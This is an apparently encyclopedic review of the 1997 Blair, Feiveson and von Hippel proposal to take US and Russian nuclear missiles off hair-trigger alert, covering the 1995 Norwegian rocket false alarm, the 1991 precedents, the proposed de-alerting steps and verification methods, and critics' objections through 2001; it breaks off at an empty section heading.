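# "Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert": the 1997 proposal by Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel

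## The danger of a mistaken launch as it looked in 1997

In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, published in the November 1997 issue of *Scientific American*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel argued that the United States and Russia should make most of their nuclear missiles physically unable to launch within minutes. They called this "de-alerting", a reversible physical step that lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon but keeps it in the arsenal. They asked the American president to act first, by order, without waiting for a treaty, and they expected Russia to follow. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and was then an analyst at the Brookings Institution. Harold Feiveson had worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist, had worked for the White House science adviser. Both taught at Princeton.

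The Cold War had ended about six years earlier, and Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel thought a deliberate surprise attack by either the United States or Russia was a remote possibility. They feared a launch in error, or one by officers without authority. They called the readiness that made such a launch possible "hair-trigger alert". The US military rejects that phrase and speaks of high or day-to-day alert. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, attributes the phrase to opponents of nuclear weapons.

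### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. A government that rejects this option has to ride out the attack, waiting until the warheads land before deciding what to do with its remaining forces.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from a silo, truck or railway car, takes about 25 minutes to fly between the two countries. A missile from a Western submarine in the North Atlantic, some 2,000 miles from Moscow, takes about 15. Russian procedures therefore had to fit into less than 15 minutes, and Blair and colleagues allot a few minutes to detecting the attack, a few to the decision at the top and a few to sending out the order. Blair's 1995 book, excerpted at length in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998), gives a more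 detailed timeline. Four to six minutes after an American liftoff, the Russian president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff join an emergency conference call. They deliberate for no more than three minutes, and they normally have to give permission to fire within ten minutes of the American launch.

The United States would have had only a little more time. Blair estimated that about 20 minutes would pass between the detection of Russian ICBMs and the first impacts. The launch order would take two minutes to reach the crews, the crews would take three to fire the Minutemen, and the missiles would take several more to fly clear of their bases. That would leave the president and his advisers about ten minutes to talk.

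Planners on both sides accepted such a schedule because they still prepared for a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy their nuclear forces before they could use them. To deter one, they wanted to be able to retaliate against the full range of military targets, including the other side's nuclear installations. With thousands of targets to hit, they needed the silo-based missiles, but silos and command posts are fixed and vulnerable, so the missiles had to be launched before they were destroyed. American planners wanted to destroy at least 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each category. Blair estimated that US forces on day-to-day alert would destroy 47 percent of all the targets if they rode out an attack before retaliating, and 66 percent if the ICBMs were launched on warning, which was still too little. But the list had about 2,500 targets in 1995, so even 47 percent meant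 nearly 1,200 targets destroyed, and it is hard to imagine an attacker who would not be deterred by that.

General Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command from 1991 to 1994, confirmed the mechanism from experience. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories largely finished in 1998, Karas (2001) quotes Butler on how planners who could not guarantee the required damage after riding out an attack responded with procedures that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. Officially, however, the United States would not rely on launch on warning, as Secretary of Defense William Cohen wrote in 1998, though no adversary could be sure that it would wait.

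Russian officials had stronger reasons for haste. Survivable warheads, those an attacker could not expect to destroy, sit mostly on submarines at sea and on mobile launchers hidden in the field. Russia could no longer afford to keep many there. According to Blair and colleagues, the navy typically had two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. One or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles were in the field, while about 40 more, with nine missiles each, stood in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. The General Staff evidently feared that it could fire only tens of missiles after a systematic American attack. So Russia had readied some of its submarines in port and its missiles in garages to launch on warning as well.

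Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed the research institute of Russia's missile forces, told an American audience in August 1997 that Russia relied mainly on the survivability of its mobile missiles. That is hard to reconcile with the garages. It also conflicts with a statement by Igor Sergeyev, the incoming defense minister, who had told a Moscow newspaper two months earlier that only the land-based missile force could strike back while an aggressor's missiles were still in flight, and that it could launch within a few tens of seconds.

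### How many warheads stood ready

Blair and colleagues estimated that the United States and Russia could together fire more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour. Karas compiled his own count from a US Strategic Command briefing chart and a private research group's estimates.

| Warheads ready to launch | Blair and colleagues | Karas |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | a large fraction of about 2,000 | 1,700 of 2,000 |
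| US submarines | about 1,000 | 630 of 3,456 |
| Russian land-based missiles | a large fraction of about 3,500 | 2,380 of 3,589 |
| Russian submarines | 300 to 400 | 1,504 of 2,272 |
| Sum | more than 5,000 | 6,214 |

The largest gap is in the figure for Russian submarines, which Karas himself distrusts. He took Sergeyev's remark that two-thirds of the land-based missile force stood ready, applied the same share to the submarines, counted boats in port, and called the result "probably extremely optimistic." With the lower submarine figure of 300 to 400, the Russian part of his total falls to about 2,700 and the whole to between 5,000 and 5,100, which supports the article's total. In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, Butler's second successor at Strategic Command, gave reporters a similar Russian figure of "almost 3,000 weapons on alert," according to excerpts in the Northeast Asia Peace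 and Security Network's *Interview with Defense Writer's Group* (1998).

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

"Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert" opens with a false alarm. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* later reconstructed it in detail in an article that Roberts (1998) entered into the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry notified neighboring countries by letter that a research rocket would go up between 15 January and 10 February, depending on the weather. The letter reached Moscow but never got to the radar crews. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962. This one, a four-stage Black Brant XII built with American help to study the northern lights, was bigger than any of them.

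The rocket lifted off from an island on Norway's northwest coast. Its last stage burned out ninety-three seconds later, while it was climbing nearly straight up. Russian radar operators saw an object that rose from waters where American submarines patrolled and shed its stages as a Trident submarine missile would. A real missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The operators risked a reprimand if they raised a false alarm and something far worse if they stayed silent, so they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the report upward. An alarm then sounded on the briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Yeltsin talked with the other two by telephone while all three followed the rocket's track on their terminals. After about eight minutes, senior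 officers concluded that the rocket was heading far out to sea. In *Bruce Blair*, a Frontline interview for American public television, Blair puts the deadline for a decision at ten minutes.

Everything up to that point is history, or at least someone's testimony, but the timeline in Blair and colleagues' article continues for another 40 minutes. Between minutes 7 and 13, the Russian president orders his missiles to fire. A note in parentheses marks that order as the start of a fictional scenario, and in reality no one ordered a launch. In the scenario, Russian ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 14 and 20, the American president orders a reply between minutes 35 and 41, and the first Russian warhead destroys Washington a few minutes later.

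People have long disputed how close Yeltsin came to ordering a launch. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age," and according to a history page of EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, Russia "almost" launched an attack. Bailey and Barish report the opposite view, that the system worked as it should: operators saw a missile, and leaders raised readiness in case it was an attack. Dvorkin saw no danger, "none at all." Blair himself described a limited reaction. He said the strategic forces received orders to raise their combat readiness, but the mobile missiles stayed in their garages and the bomber crews loaded no warheads.

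The most thorough reassessment comes from Pavel Podvig, a leading independent expert on Russian nuclear forces. In PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, but noted that officials had never disclosed the details. By the 25th anniversary, his view had changed. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he said that the alarm very probably stopped at the command center of the early-warning army, and that he found it "quite plausible" that someone staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. He rated the danger at three out of ten, and said that the Russian system was not built to fire in response to a single missile and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

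Yeltsin had a motive for mentioning the briefcase. His war in Chechnya was going badly, and within two days the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that he had brought it up to remind the West of Russian power. But Yeltsin's own statement counts against Podvig's view, as does the account by Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer, of the alarm passing through the network. Podvig relies on the system's design and on conversations with people who knew it, which are good evidence but not a record of that morning. His point about single missiles can also be answered. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, observed that although the rocket was not headed for Russia, a nuclear explosion along its path could have blinded Russian radars to a larger attack behind it.

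On the evidence now available, "near miss" is too strong a term for the January 1995 incident. "Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert" still holds up fairly well, because its argument didn't depend on Yeltsin having been close to launching. Blair conceded in a Frontline interview that the political calm at the time had made the incident less dangerous, but said the same confusion in a crisis could carry a very high risk. There had also been false alarms before. In 1979 crews at an American warning center mistakenly loaded a tape simulating an all-out attack, and in 1980 a cheap computer chip failed and caused another false alarm. Each had its own cause, so fixing one did little to prevent the next.

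### The decay of Russian warning and control

Russia's poor early-warning equipment made a false alarm more dangerous, because the people who had to judge it lacked reliable information. Blair and colleagues wrote that only a third of Russia's modern early-warning radars worked at all and that at least two of the nine slots for missile-warning satellites were empty. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left about half the original radar sites in other countries, according to Hoffman, and Latvia was about to close one that covered the critical northwestern approach. The satellites watched the American missile fields but covered the oceans incompletely. Postol calculated that Russia might fail to detect a missile fired at Moscow from the Pacific near Alaska.

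"Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert" also cites problems with Russia's personnel and equipment. Local utilities cut off power to nuclear weapons installations over unpaid bills. Seven times in the fall of 1996, thieves looking for copper cut into communications cables and severely disrupted work at nuclear weapons centers. Control equipment sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. Crews trained less, and many lacked decent housing. Early in 1997, the institute that had designed the control system for the land-based missiles went on strike over unpaid wages. Within days, Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned that without more money Russia might soon reach a threshold beyond which its missiles would become "uncontrollable." Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel acknowledged that he may have been seeking a larger budget.

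Russian leaders quickly denied all this. Sergeyev, then commander of the missile forces, said that the system was not on the verge of failure, and Yeltsin and the prime minister backed him. Bailey and Barish point out that in March Rodionov himself declared the nuclear forces "reliable and stable." But he later told Hoffman that Yeltsin had admonished him for his earlier statement, which makes the retraction somewhat less convincing. Better support for the official view came from Habiger, who toured Russian command posts in late 1997 and reported that every level, from the national center down to the individual unit, could block a launch. Robert Bykov, a retired Russian colonel, had confirmed from his own experience in the service that missile regiments occasionally reported themselves in combat mode, but he too thought that the main system could prevent an accidental launch. Blair had concluded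 in 1993 that Russian safeguards should be able to cope with disobedient officers and social upheaval.

These reassurances mostly concern the risk of an unauthorized launch. They do little to address the risk that a leader with full authority would order a launch based on bad information. General Vladimir Yakovlev, Sergeyev's successor at the missile forces, conceded in 1998 that the loss of the Latvian radar station was a disadvantage, but he said that a replacement was planned in Belarus and that the situation was "not dangerous."

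### Where the idea came from

Most of the analysis in the article comes from two earlier books by Blair. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) described how each country's command system favored early launch. *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995) argued that the basic nuclear danger was now a breakdown of Russian control rather than of deterrence, and proposed that all the nuclear powers take all their weapons off alert. The 1995 book also included several of the practical steps proposed in 1997, such as putting a safety pin in the missile's ignition mechanism.

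Blair gained prominent allies in 1997. In June he and Sam Nunn, a former senator from Georgia, argued for de-alerting in a *Washington Post* article, "From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety." Butler, a retired general, had become a public advocate of disarmament. He attributed his change of mind partly to his first visit to the Soviet Union, where the poverty convinced him that he had been "dealing with a caricature all those years." The record of a February U.S. Senate hearing, *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997), includes his joint statement on reducing nuclear weapons with Andrew Goodpaster, another retired general. A National Academy of Sciences committee also endorsed de-alerting that year in its report *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

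### The precedents of 1991 and 1994

Butler had also helped bring about the precedent that Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel valued most. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush acted on Butler's advice and ordered American strategic bombers to stand down. Since 1957 some of them had always been in the air or on the ground fully loaded with their engines running, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. Bush also ended the alert of 450 Minuteman II missiles and of the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, all due for elimination under START I, the first US-Russian strategic arms reduction treaty. The stand-down took a few days. Bailey and Barish count only the bombers as true de-alerting, because they stayed in the force. They class the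 Minuteman II order as deactivation, which means taking a weapon out of service ahead of its scheduled elimination.

Blair and colleagues write that Moscow reciprocated. A week later, by their account, Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and confined the rail-based missiles to their garrisons. General Habiger disagreed. He told reporters in 1998 that Gorbachev had said at a press conference that he would match the Minuteman step, "but he never did," and that the Russians had matched six of 19 American measures since 1990.

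Part of the quarrel is about words, since the authors describe an order and Habiger its execution. The announcement itself is beyond doubt, and Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, dates it to 5 October 1991. The 

A research group that publishes declassified government documents credits the two leaders' combined initiatives in its 2016 collection with "real disarmament at lightning speed." That verdict covers the whole exchange, including the thousands of short-range weapons that both countries withdrew, and does not establish whether the 500 missiles came off alert. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organization, the pledges were political and had no provision for verification, so outsiders can hardly establish who complied. Habiger's denial about the missiles has therefore been neither proved nor refuted. Gorbachev's decision on the rail-based missiles did hold,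 and they were still in their garrisons in 1997.

The other precedent was weaker, as Blair and colleagues acknowledged. In 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. In hostile testimony to a House subcommittee, *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) counted 147 public claims by the president and senior officials that no Russian missiles targeted the United States. Waller objected that nobody could verify the agreement, and quoted Sergeyev telling American television that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes." A Russian specialist told Hoffman that retargeting alone would take 10 to 15 seconds. The agreement also did not protect against an accidental launch. Blair and colleagues explained that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target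 would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target, and that neither country could order a missile to destroy itself in flight.

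## What the November 1997 article proposed

Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted to go further than the 1994 agreement on targeting, with changes that someone would have to undo by hand, one weapon at a time. They listed six steps for the American president to order and five for the Russian president to order in response, and estimated that most of the work would take a year or two. The START III framework, which Clinton and Yeltsin endorsed at Helsinki in March 1997, would cut each country to about 2,000 strategic warheads by 2007, but half of those could still be ready to launch within minutes.

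| Weapons | American steps | Russian steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Store the warheads of all 50 MX missiles; pin open the safety switches of all Minuteman IIIs (about 500) | Store the warheads of the 10 SS-24s in silos; immobilize the other silo missiles due for retirement under START II |
| Mobile land-based missiles | None in the arsenal | Store the warheads of the 36 SS-24s on railway cars; disable truck launchers for at least a few hours |
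| Submarines | Store the warheads of eight boats due for retirement; cut the load of every other missile from eight warheads to four; replace the W88 warheads; keep boats at sea at least 24 hours from readiness and most of them out of range | Store the warheads of the 15 boats likeliest to retire; keep all others at least 24 hours from readiness |
| Inspection | Let Russia check the changes under START I | |

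Many of these weapons were already due to be retired. Bailey and Barish complained that most of the proposals were really early deactivation or one-sided reductions. That criticism is fair for the MX, the SS-24 and the retiring submarines, but not for the Minuteman III, the submarines that would stay in service or Russia's truck-mounted missiles. Reversal times matter most for the weapons in this second group, because their owners still counted on being able to use them.

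### Why the United States was to move first

Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States act first because it had the stronger forces and the more cohesive command system. To ease Russia's fear of losing its missiles, the American president would begin by taking off alert the warheads best able to destroy silos and underground command posts. These were the 500 warheads on the MX missiles, ten on each, and about 400 high-yield W88s on some of the submarine-launched Trident II missiles.

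Karas also ranked these as the greatest threats to Russian silos, and thought the submarine missiles might worry Russia more because they could arrive with little warning. But he doubted that removing the two types would be enough. The smaller W76 warhead on other Trident missiles might also be able to destroy silos, and almost any American weapon could destroy a submarine in port or a truck in its garage. He also cited Geoffrey Forden of the Congressional Budget Office, who said Russians had told him that they did not worry much about poor warning of a Trident strike, because they did not believe the United States would attack without launching its ICBMs too. If Moscow generally took that view, immobilizing the Minutemen would have reassured it at least as much as storing the W88s.

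Without a Russian promise to reciprocate, Blair and colleagues relied on the example of 1991, a report that the Russian defense ministry was seriously studying the idea, and their own belief that such a large American step would persuade Moscow to follow.

### Missiles in silos

The quickest measure used a safety switch already installed in the equipment room of every Minuteman silo. The switch protects maintenance crews from an accidental launch while they work underground. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) describes how it works. A worker turns a key and pulls out a locking pin, which opens a circuit so that a launch command can no longer ignite the first-stage motor. The two launch officers, in a bunker several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. To reverse the step, two maintenance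 workers and two guards have to drive to the silo, climb down and reset the switch, and the launch crew then runs a test.

Estimates of the time needed to return the whole missile force to alert differ by a factor of eight, but even the shortest rules out launch on warning. In 1994 US Strategic Command estimated about four days for 580 missiles. Blair later calculated about half a day for 450. He assumed two teams for each group of ten missiles, an hour for preparation and travel, an hour and a half at each silo and nine minutes' drive between silos. Most of the time at each silo is the hour it takes for a security plug in the entrance hatch to open. Each team would finish its five silos in about nine hours, but the Air Force would need 90 teams ready to go. Bailey and Barish, who opposed the idea, also thought that crews could reverse such steps within hours.

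The Air Force had used the switch on a large scale in the Minuteman II stand-down of 1991. The National Park Service reports that President Bush allowed 72 hours for it. According to an official history by Strategic Air Command (1991), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the secretary of defense signed the order on the morning of 28 September. Launch officers removed the control panels and codes needed to send a launch command, and at 2:59 that afternoon General Butler heard that every Minuteman II was off alert. Over the next two days, maintenance crews set the safety switches at all 450 silos. They finished at Alpha 9, near Stockett, Montana, where the first Minuteman had gone on alert in 1962.

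Those missiles never returned to alert. The Air Force removed them and their warheads and destroyed the last of the silos at the end of 1997. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast crews can disable a missile force, but only indirect evidence of how fast they could restore one.

Blair and colleagues meant the switch as a first step. If Russia reciprocated, they wanted the United States to immobilize the Minutemen in a way that took much longer to reverse. For missiles due for elimination under START II, the American government preferred to remove the warheads. At Helsinki the two presidents had agreed to give each other five more years to dismantle such missiles, until the end of 2007, if they deactivated them by the end of 2003 "by removing their nuclear warheads or taking other jointly agreed steps." Blair and colleagues wrote that replacing the warheads would take weeks. Karas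 estimated hours to days for a single missile and weeks to months for tens or hundreds. In his 1995 book, Blair had warned that the Air Force was so short of transport, equipment and trained crews that reloading the whole Minuteman force would take years. Satellites could detect the work in progress, and START I inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no warheads.

Russian experts objected that their country had nowhere to store so many warheads, and they were considering three alternatives that would leave the warheads on the missiles:

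- **Immobilizing the silo lid.** A Russian lid swings open on a hinge driven by high-pressure gas. With the gas generator removed, a crew would need a large crane to lift it.
- **Removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight.** Karas put the time to reverse this kind of step at hours or at most days. An inspector could see that the battery was missing, but without detailed knowledge of the design could not be sure that the missile had no backup.
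- **Replacing the pointed nose cone with a flat cover.** The cover would shelter the warheads, but the missile could not fly properly with it on. Karas expected the reversal time to be similar, and wanted engineers to establish first whether a missile might manage to leave the atmosphere without its normal nose.

### Submarines

In 1997, about half of the American missile submarines at sea were on "modified alert" while traveling to their patrol areas. Their crews needed about 18 hours of preparation, such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes, before they could fire. Blair and colleagues proposed that most boats stay in that condition. To lengthen the preparation time to 24 hours or more, crews could take the guidance systems out of the missiles and store them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they had no access to their missiles from inside the boat, and the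 article does not explain how Russian submarines at sea were to reach the 24-hour standard. The United States kept no submarines in port on alert. Russia was to pledge to keep the missiles on its own submarines in port off alert and to make their condition obvious to American observers.

The other submarine steps concerned warheads. The United States planned to retire four of its 18 submarines under START II and would probably retire four more under START III. Blair and colleagues wanted the warheads from all eight put into storage immediately. On the remaining submarines, each missile would carry four warheads instead of eight, and lower-yield types would replace the W88s. They did not say how long reversing these steps would take, but a submarine would have to return to port or meet a supply ship to get its warheads back. START I inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but as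 Bailey and Barish pointed out, the warheads were covered during inspections, so inspectors could not tell a W88 from another type.

Keeping submarines out of range would delay a launch by the time it takes to sail back, which could be one or more days. The smaller load partly offsets this because a lighter missile can fly farther, though Karas thought it might lose accuracy at the longer range. He also worked out how Russia could check that submarines were out of range without learning where the whole fleet was. Russia would name one submarine, which would have to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm its position and report it to their government only after an agreed delay.

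Nobody had a comparable way to verify modified alert. Karas judged that the other side could not see it at all, and Blair and colleagues acknowledged that neither country could determine the condition of the other's submarines at sea "without rather elaborate verification arrangements." They still listed the step and left verification for later talks, so until then Russia would have had to rely on American assurances.

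### Russia's mobile missiles

The garages for Russia's truck-mounted SS-25 missiles had sliding roofs. On an order to fire, the roof would open and the launcher would tilt the missile upright and fire it from inside the garage. Blair and colleagues suggested altering the garages to prevent such launches, or disabling the launchers in a way that would take at least a few hours to repair.

A disabled launcher still has to be able to drive away and hide, so Karas specified that the measure should prevent launch without immobilizing the truck, and that the crew should be able to reverse it in the field. Inspectors would have to check the launchers often, because a few men with tools could reverse the measure in hours and might get in through a wall or floor without opening the garage door. Inspecting a truck in hiding would give away its position. The United States had no mobile missiles to open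 to inspection in return.

### How each country could check

Blair and colleagues proposed to verify these measures mostly by means that existed in 1997. Satellites could count the submarines in port, and inspectors could check most of the other measures during the random visits that START I allowed. The United States would let Russia use some of its yearly inspections for this purpose and would accept additional inspections if Russia did too. For the longer term, they proposed electronic seals that would show whether anyone had put a removed part back. The seals would report by encrypted satellite link, so a country could check far more often than it could by sending inspectors.

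These methods suit silos best. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, a technical study that took no position on whether de-alerting was desirable, explains why. Silo locations are already known, so a sensor can transmit from one without revealing anything secret. The same signal from a truck would reveal where the truck was hidden, and monitoring a submarine without exposing it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

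Engineers therefore worked mainly on silos. Karas suggested monitoring silo doors remotely, so that each country would quickly learn of any large-scale activity at the other's missiles. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) compared the cost and effectiveness of several ways to do this. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* describes a cruder design, in which each silo would lie under 20 meters of earth that would take bulldozers hours to clear. Sensors in the earth would send an authenticated "undisturbed" signal about once a minute.

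### How many warheads would remain

Before the proposed changes, 50 American MX missiles carried ten warheads each and 500 Minuteman IIIs carried three each, for a total of 2,000. Twelve submarines were at sea, each with 24 missiles carrying eight warheads apiece, for a total of 2,304. Under the proposal, the MX warheads would be in storage and the 1,500 Minuteman warheads would be on missiles that could not be launched. Six submarines would be at sea, with four warheads on each of their 24 missiles, leaving 576 warheads beyond an attacker's reach. Blair and colleagues considered that ample to deter anyone, since each warhead could destroy the center of a large city.

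Russia would have 137 to 418 warheads in hiding, with 128 to 400 on its two submarines on patrol and 9 to 18 on trucks in the field. The American figure is 1.4 to 4.2 times as large. Most of Russia's strength would remain in about 340 silos holding some 2,700 warheads, or eight per silo, compared with three per silo in the Minuteman force.

That concentration made Russia's silos the more rewarding targets. Karas estimated that an attacker would need about two warheads for each silo, so the United States could destroy 2,700 warheads with 680 of its own, while Russia would have to use 1,000 to destroy 1,500. But only 576 American warheads would have been at sea, and the types most effective against silos would have been in storage. The submarines on patrol could not have disarmed Russia by themselves, and the Minutemen could not have been launched until crews had visited them one by one. In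 theory, the American steps would therefore have removed the threat of a sudden first strike on Russia's silos. The reassurance would have lasted only while the Minutemen stayed disabled, which could have been as little as half a day with only the safety switch to reset.

The Russian list was also looser than the American one. It covered silo missiles due for retirement under START II, but that treaty let Russia keep up to 105 SS-19s if it cut each from six warheads to one. The list did not clearly require Russia to immobilize those missiles, whereas the United States was to disable all its silo missiles.

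### Blair's revisions of March 1998

Four months after the article appeared, Blair presented a revised plan to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Hearings on The Changing Strategic Landscape of Nuclear Policy*, Blair (1998) said that any de-alerting plan had to actually lengthen launch preparations, allow adequate verification, and keep a core of weapons that could survive any attack.

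Most of Blair's changes concerned submarines. He now counted on retiring four boats instead of eight, but wanted only a third of the fleet at sea instead of two-thirds. That meant five boats at sea with 480 warheads, at 24 missiles per boat and four warheads per missile. Storing the guidance sets on board was optional in the article, but Blair made it part of the plan. He estimated that a crew would need about three days to reinstall all 24. Seals on the missiles would let inspectors confirm after a patrol that no missile had gone on high alert. The boats would patrol many days' sailing from their targets, for instance in the southern hemisphere, and would periodically disclose their positions, one boat at a time.

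The 480 warheads were also his answer to cheating. They would survive whatever Russia did, so Russia would gain little by secretly putting missiles back on alert, and American security would not depend on discovering it in time.

For the land-based missiles, Blair planned for a future START III force of 300 Minutemen with one warhead each. Crews would remove the warheads and store them in nearby empty silos, one to a silo, so that an attacker could not destroy them all by hitting a few depots. This plan was 50 silos short, because retiring 200 Minutemen and 50 MX missiles would free only 250. Blair's 2008 essay *De-alerting Strategic Forces* proposed a version with enough silos, in which 225 would hold unarmed missiles and the 225 next to them would hold the warheads. He estimated that reuniting them would take days to weeks. For immediate use he still recommended the safety switch, now combined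 with leaving electronic devices called inverters off the launch tubes of submarines going on patrol. Together these measures would put most of the force about 24 hours from readiness.

### The long-term aim

Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel hoped that the nuclear powers would eventually separate most or all warheads from their missiles and then eliminate most of both. Blair told the senators that a country with power reactors and good physicists but no weapons industry could build a bomb in several months. If putting an existing weapon back on alert also took months, he argued, a government that kept its weapons in storage would be in nearly the same position as one that had given them up. Separating the warheads would need much stricter verification than the first steps, however, because every nuclear power would have to know whether any other was making missiles ready to launch.

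Blair and colleagues expected military leaders to resist taking all missiles off alert while other countries kept weapons ready. They accepted that the United States and Russia might insist on keeping a small part of their arsenals on high alert, "perhaps hundreds of warheads each," until Britain, France and China adopted similar measures. A force of that size could still be launched by mistake, and they urged both governments to take all their missiles off alert as rapidly as possible.

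## Objections and replies, 1997 to 2001

Critics responded to the proposal within months. Bailey (1998) raised six objections to de-alerting in *Statement On Nuclear Deterrence*, at the hearing where Blair presented his revised plan. That August, she and Franklin Barish expanded them into their Livermore critique. They argued that alert weapons deter an attack because the attacker cannot count on destroying them before they are launched. Some people sympathetic to de-alerting also had doubts, mostly about how it would work in a crisis.

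### The race to re-alert

Bailey and Barish thought de-alerting would make a first strike more tempting than it was with missiles on alert. If both countries de-alerted and then quarreled, each would suspect the other of putting its missiles back into service, and whichever finished first could attack an opponent whose missiles still could not be launched. An attacker might use hidden weapons, weapons it had only pretended to de-alert, or weapons it could restore very fast. Even without cheating, each government would practice restoring its missiles faster than the other, and hurried crews might skip safety procedures. An American president might also hesitate to re-alert for fear of provoking an attack, and the weapons would then have no deterrent effect. They quote Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who thought de-alerting should count as "a permanent act of disarmament."

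Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who favored deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, had described the same problem in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* in November 1997, calling it "competitive alerting." If one country could count on restoring its force while the other was still off alert, he wrote, "the de-alerting will never happen." He concluded that de-alerting helps only if each country learns reliably when the other begins to restore its weapons, and has time to respond. It could then restore its own weapons or make them harder to hit, for instance by driving mobile missiles out of their garages.

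Blair again pointed to the 480 warheads that he planned to keep at sea. With those safe, he argued, the United States would have little reason to rush to put its other weapons back on alert if Russia did so first, even if it failed to detect the race or lost it.

The warhead counts in the 1997 article, which lists six American submarines at sea, allow a test of this reply for both countries. The table leaves out bombers, submarines in port and trucks in garages, and assumes that Russia's two submarines on patrol carry equal loads.

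| Under the 1997 proposal | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in silos | 1,500 | about 2,700 |
| Warheads at sea or hidden in the field | 576 | 137 to 418 |
| Share lost if an enemy destroys every silo | 72 percent | 87 to 95 percent |
| Warheads left if the enemy also sinks one submarine | 480 | 73 to 218 |

The reply works for the United States, because a Russian attacker that won the race and destroyed every silo would still face several hundred warheads it could not find. It is much weaker for Russia. Seventy-three warheads could still destroy dozens of cities, which ought to deter any sane American president, but a Russian planner could not be sure of keeping even those. Karas pointed out that American attack submarines would have few Russian boats to look for, and more time to disable them if the Russian crews needed hours to prepare a launch. If Russia lost both boats,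 it would have 9 to 18 warheads left, on trucks.

Blair more or less conceded the imbalance. If one side could break out of de-alerting, he said, it would be "a much larger headache for Russia than for the United States." He meant this to reassure the senators, but Karas noted that it might also discourage Russia from following the American example. Russia's best remedy would have been to send its truck-mounted launchers into the field. The 40 or so regiments in garages had about 360 warheads, enough to raise Russia's hidden force to between roughly 500 and 780 warheads. Karas thought Russia would have time for this in any realistic conflict. But American satellites might detect the garages emptying, and analysts could not easily tell whether the crews had also made the launchers ready to fire.

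Blair's reply also assumes that a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack. Keith Payne, who testified at the same hearing, disagreed. In the testimony Karas quotes, Payne argued that the United States had to cover targets in Russia, China and several regional powers, and that an American arsenal in the hundreds would tempt smaller countries to build arsenals of the same size. Dvorkin, the Russian general who had played down the 1995 alarm, argued that the threat to launch on warning also deterred large conventional wars. Because Russia's army was weak, having enough warheads survive an attack could not replace the value to Moscow of missiles that were visibly ready. Karas thought that logic and analysis could not settle how much deterrence is enough, and much of the disagreement over de-alerting is about that question.

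In his 2008 essay, Blair replied that existing forces were already "prone to break-neck re-alerting during a crisis." Karas's count for 1998 supports this. About 2,800 of the 3,456 warheads on American submarines were not ready to launch, nor were any of the roughly 1,300 assigned to bombers. Even allowing for submarines under repair, the United States could have readied thousands more warheads in a crisis. De-alerting would therefore not have created the race to re-alert, but it could have made losing that race worse. A government that falls behind today can still fire its silo missiles on warning, which it could not have done under the 1997 plan.

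Karas raised a related difficulty that Blair did not address in his reply. A false alarm is most likely to start a war during a crisis, and by then both countries might already have put their missiles back on alert. De-alerting would then protect them mainly in calm times, when leaders would be inclined to doubt an alarm anyway. Karas also offered a counterargument, comparing the two countries to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they have had time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. On balance, the objection shows that the speed of re-alerting needs as much care as the speed of de-alerting, but not that missiles are safer when they can be launched within minutes.

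### Hidden spares and unseen submarines

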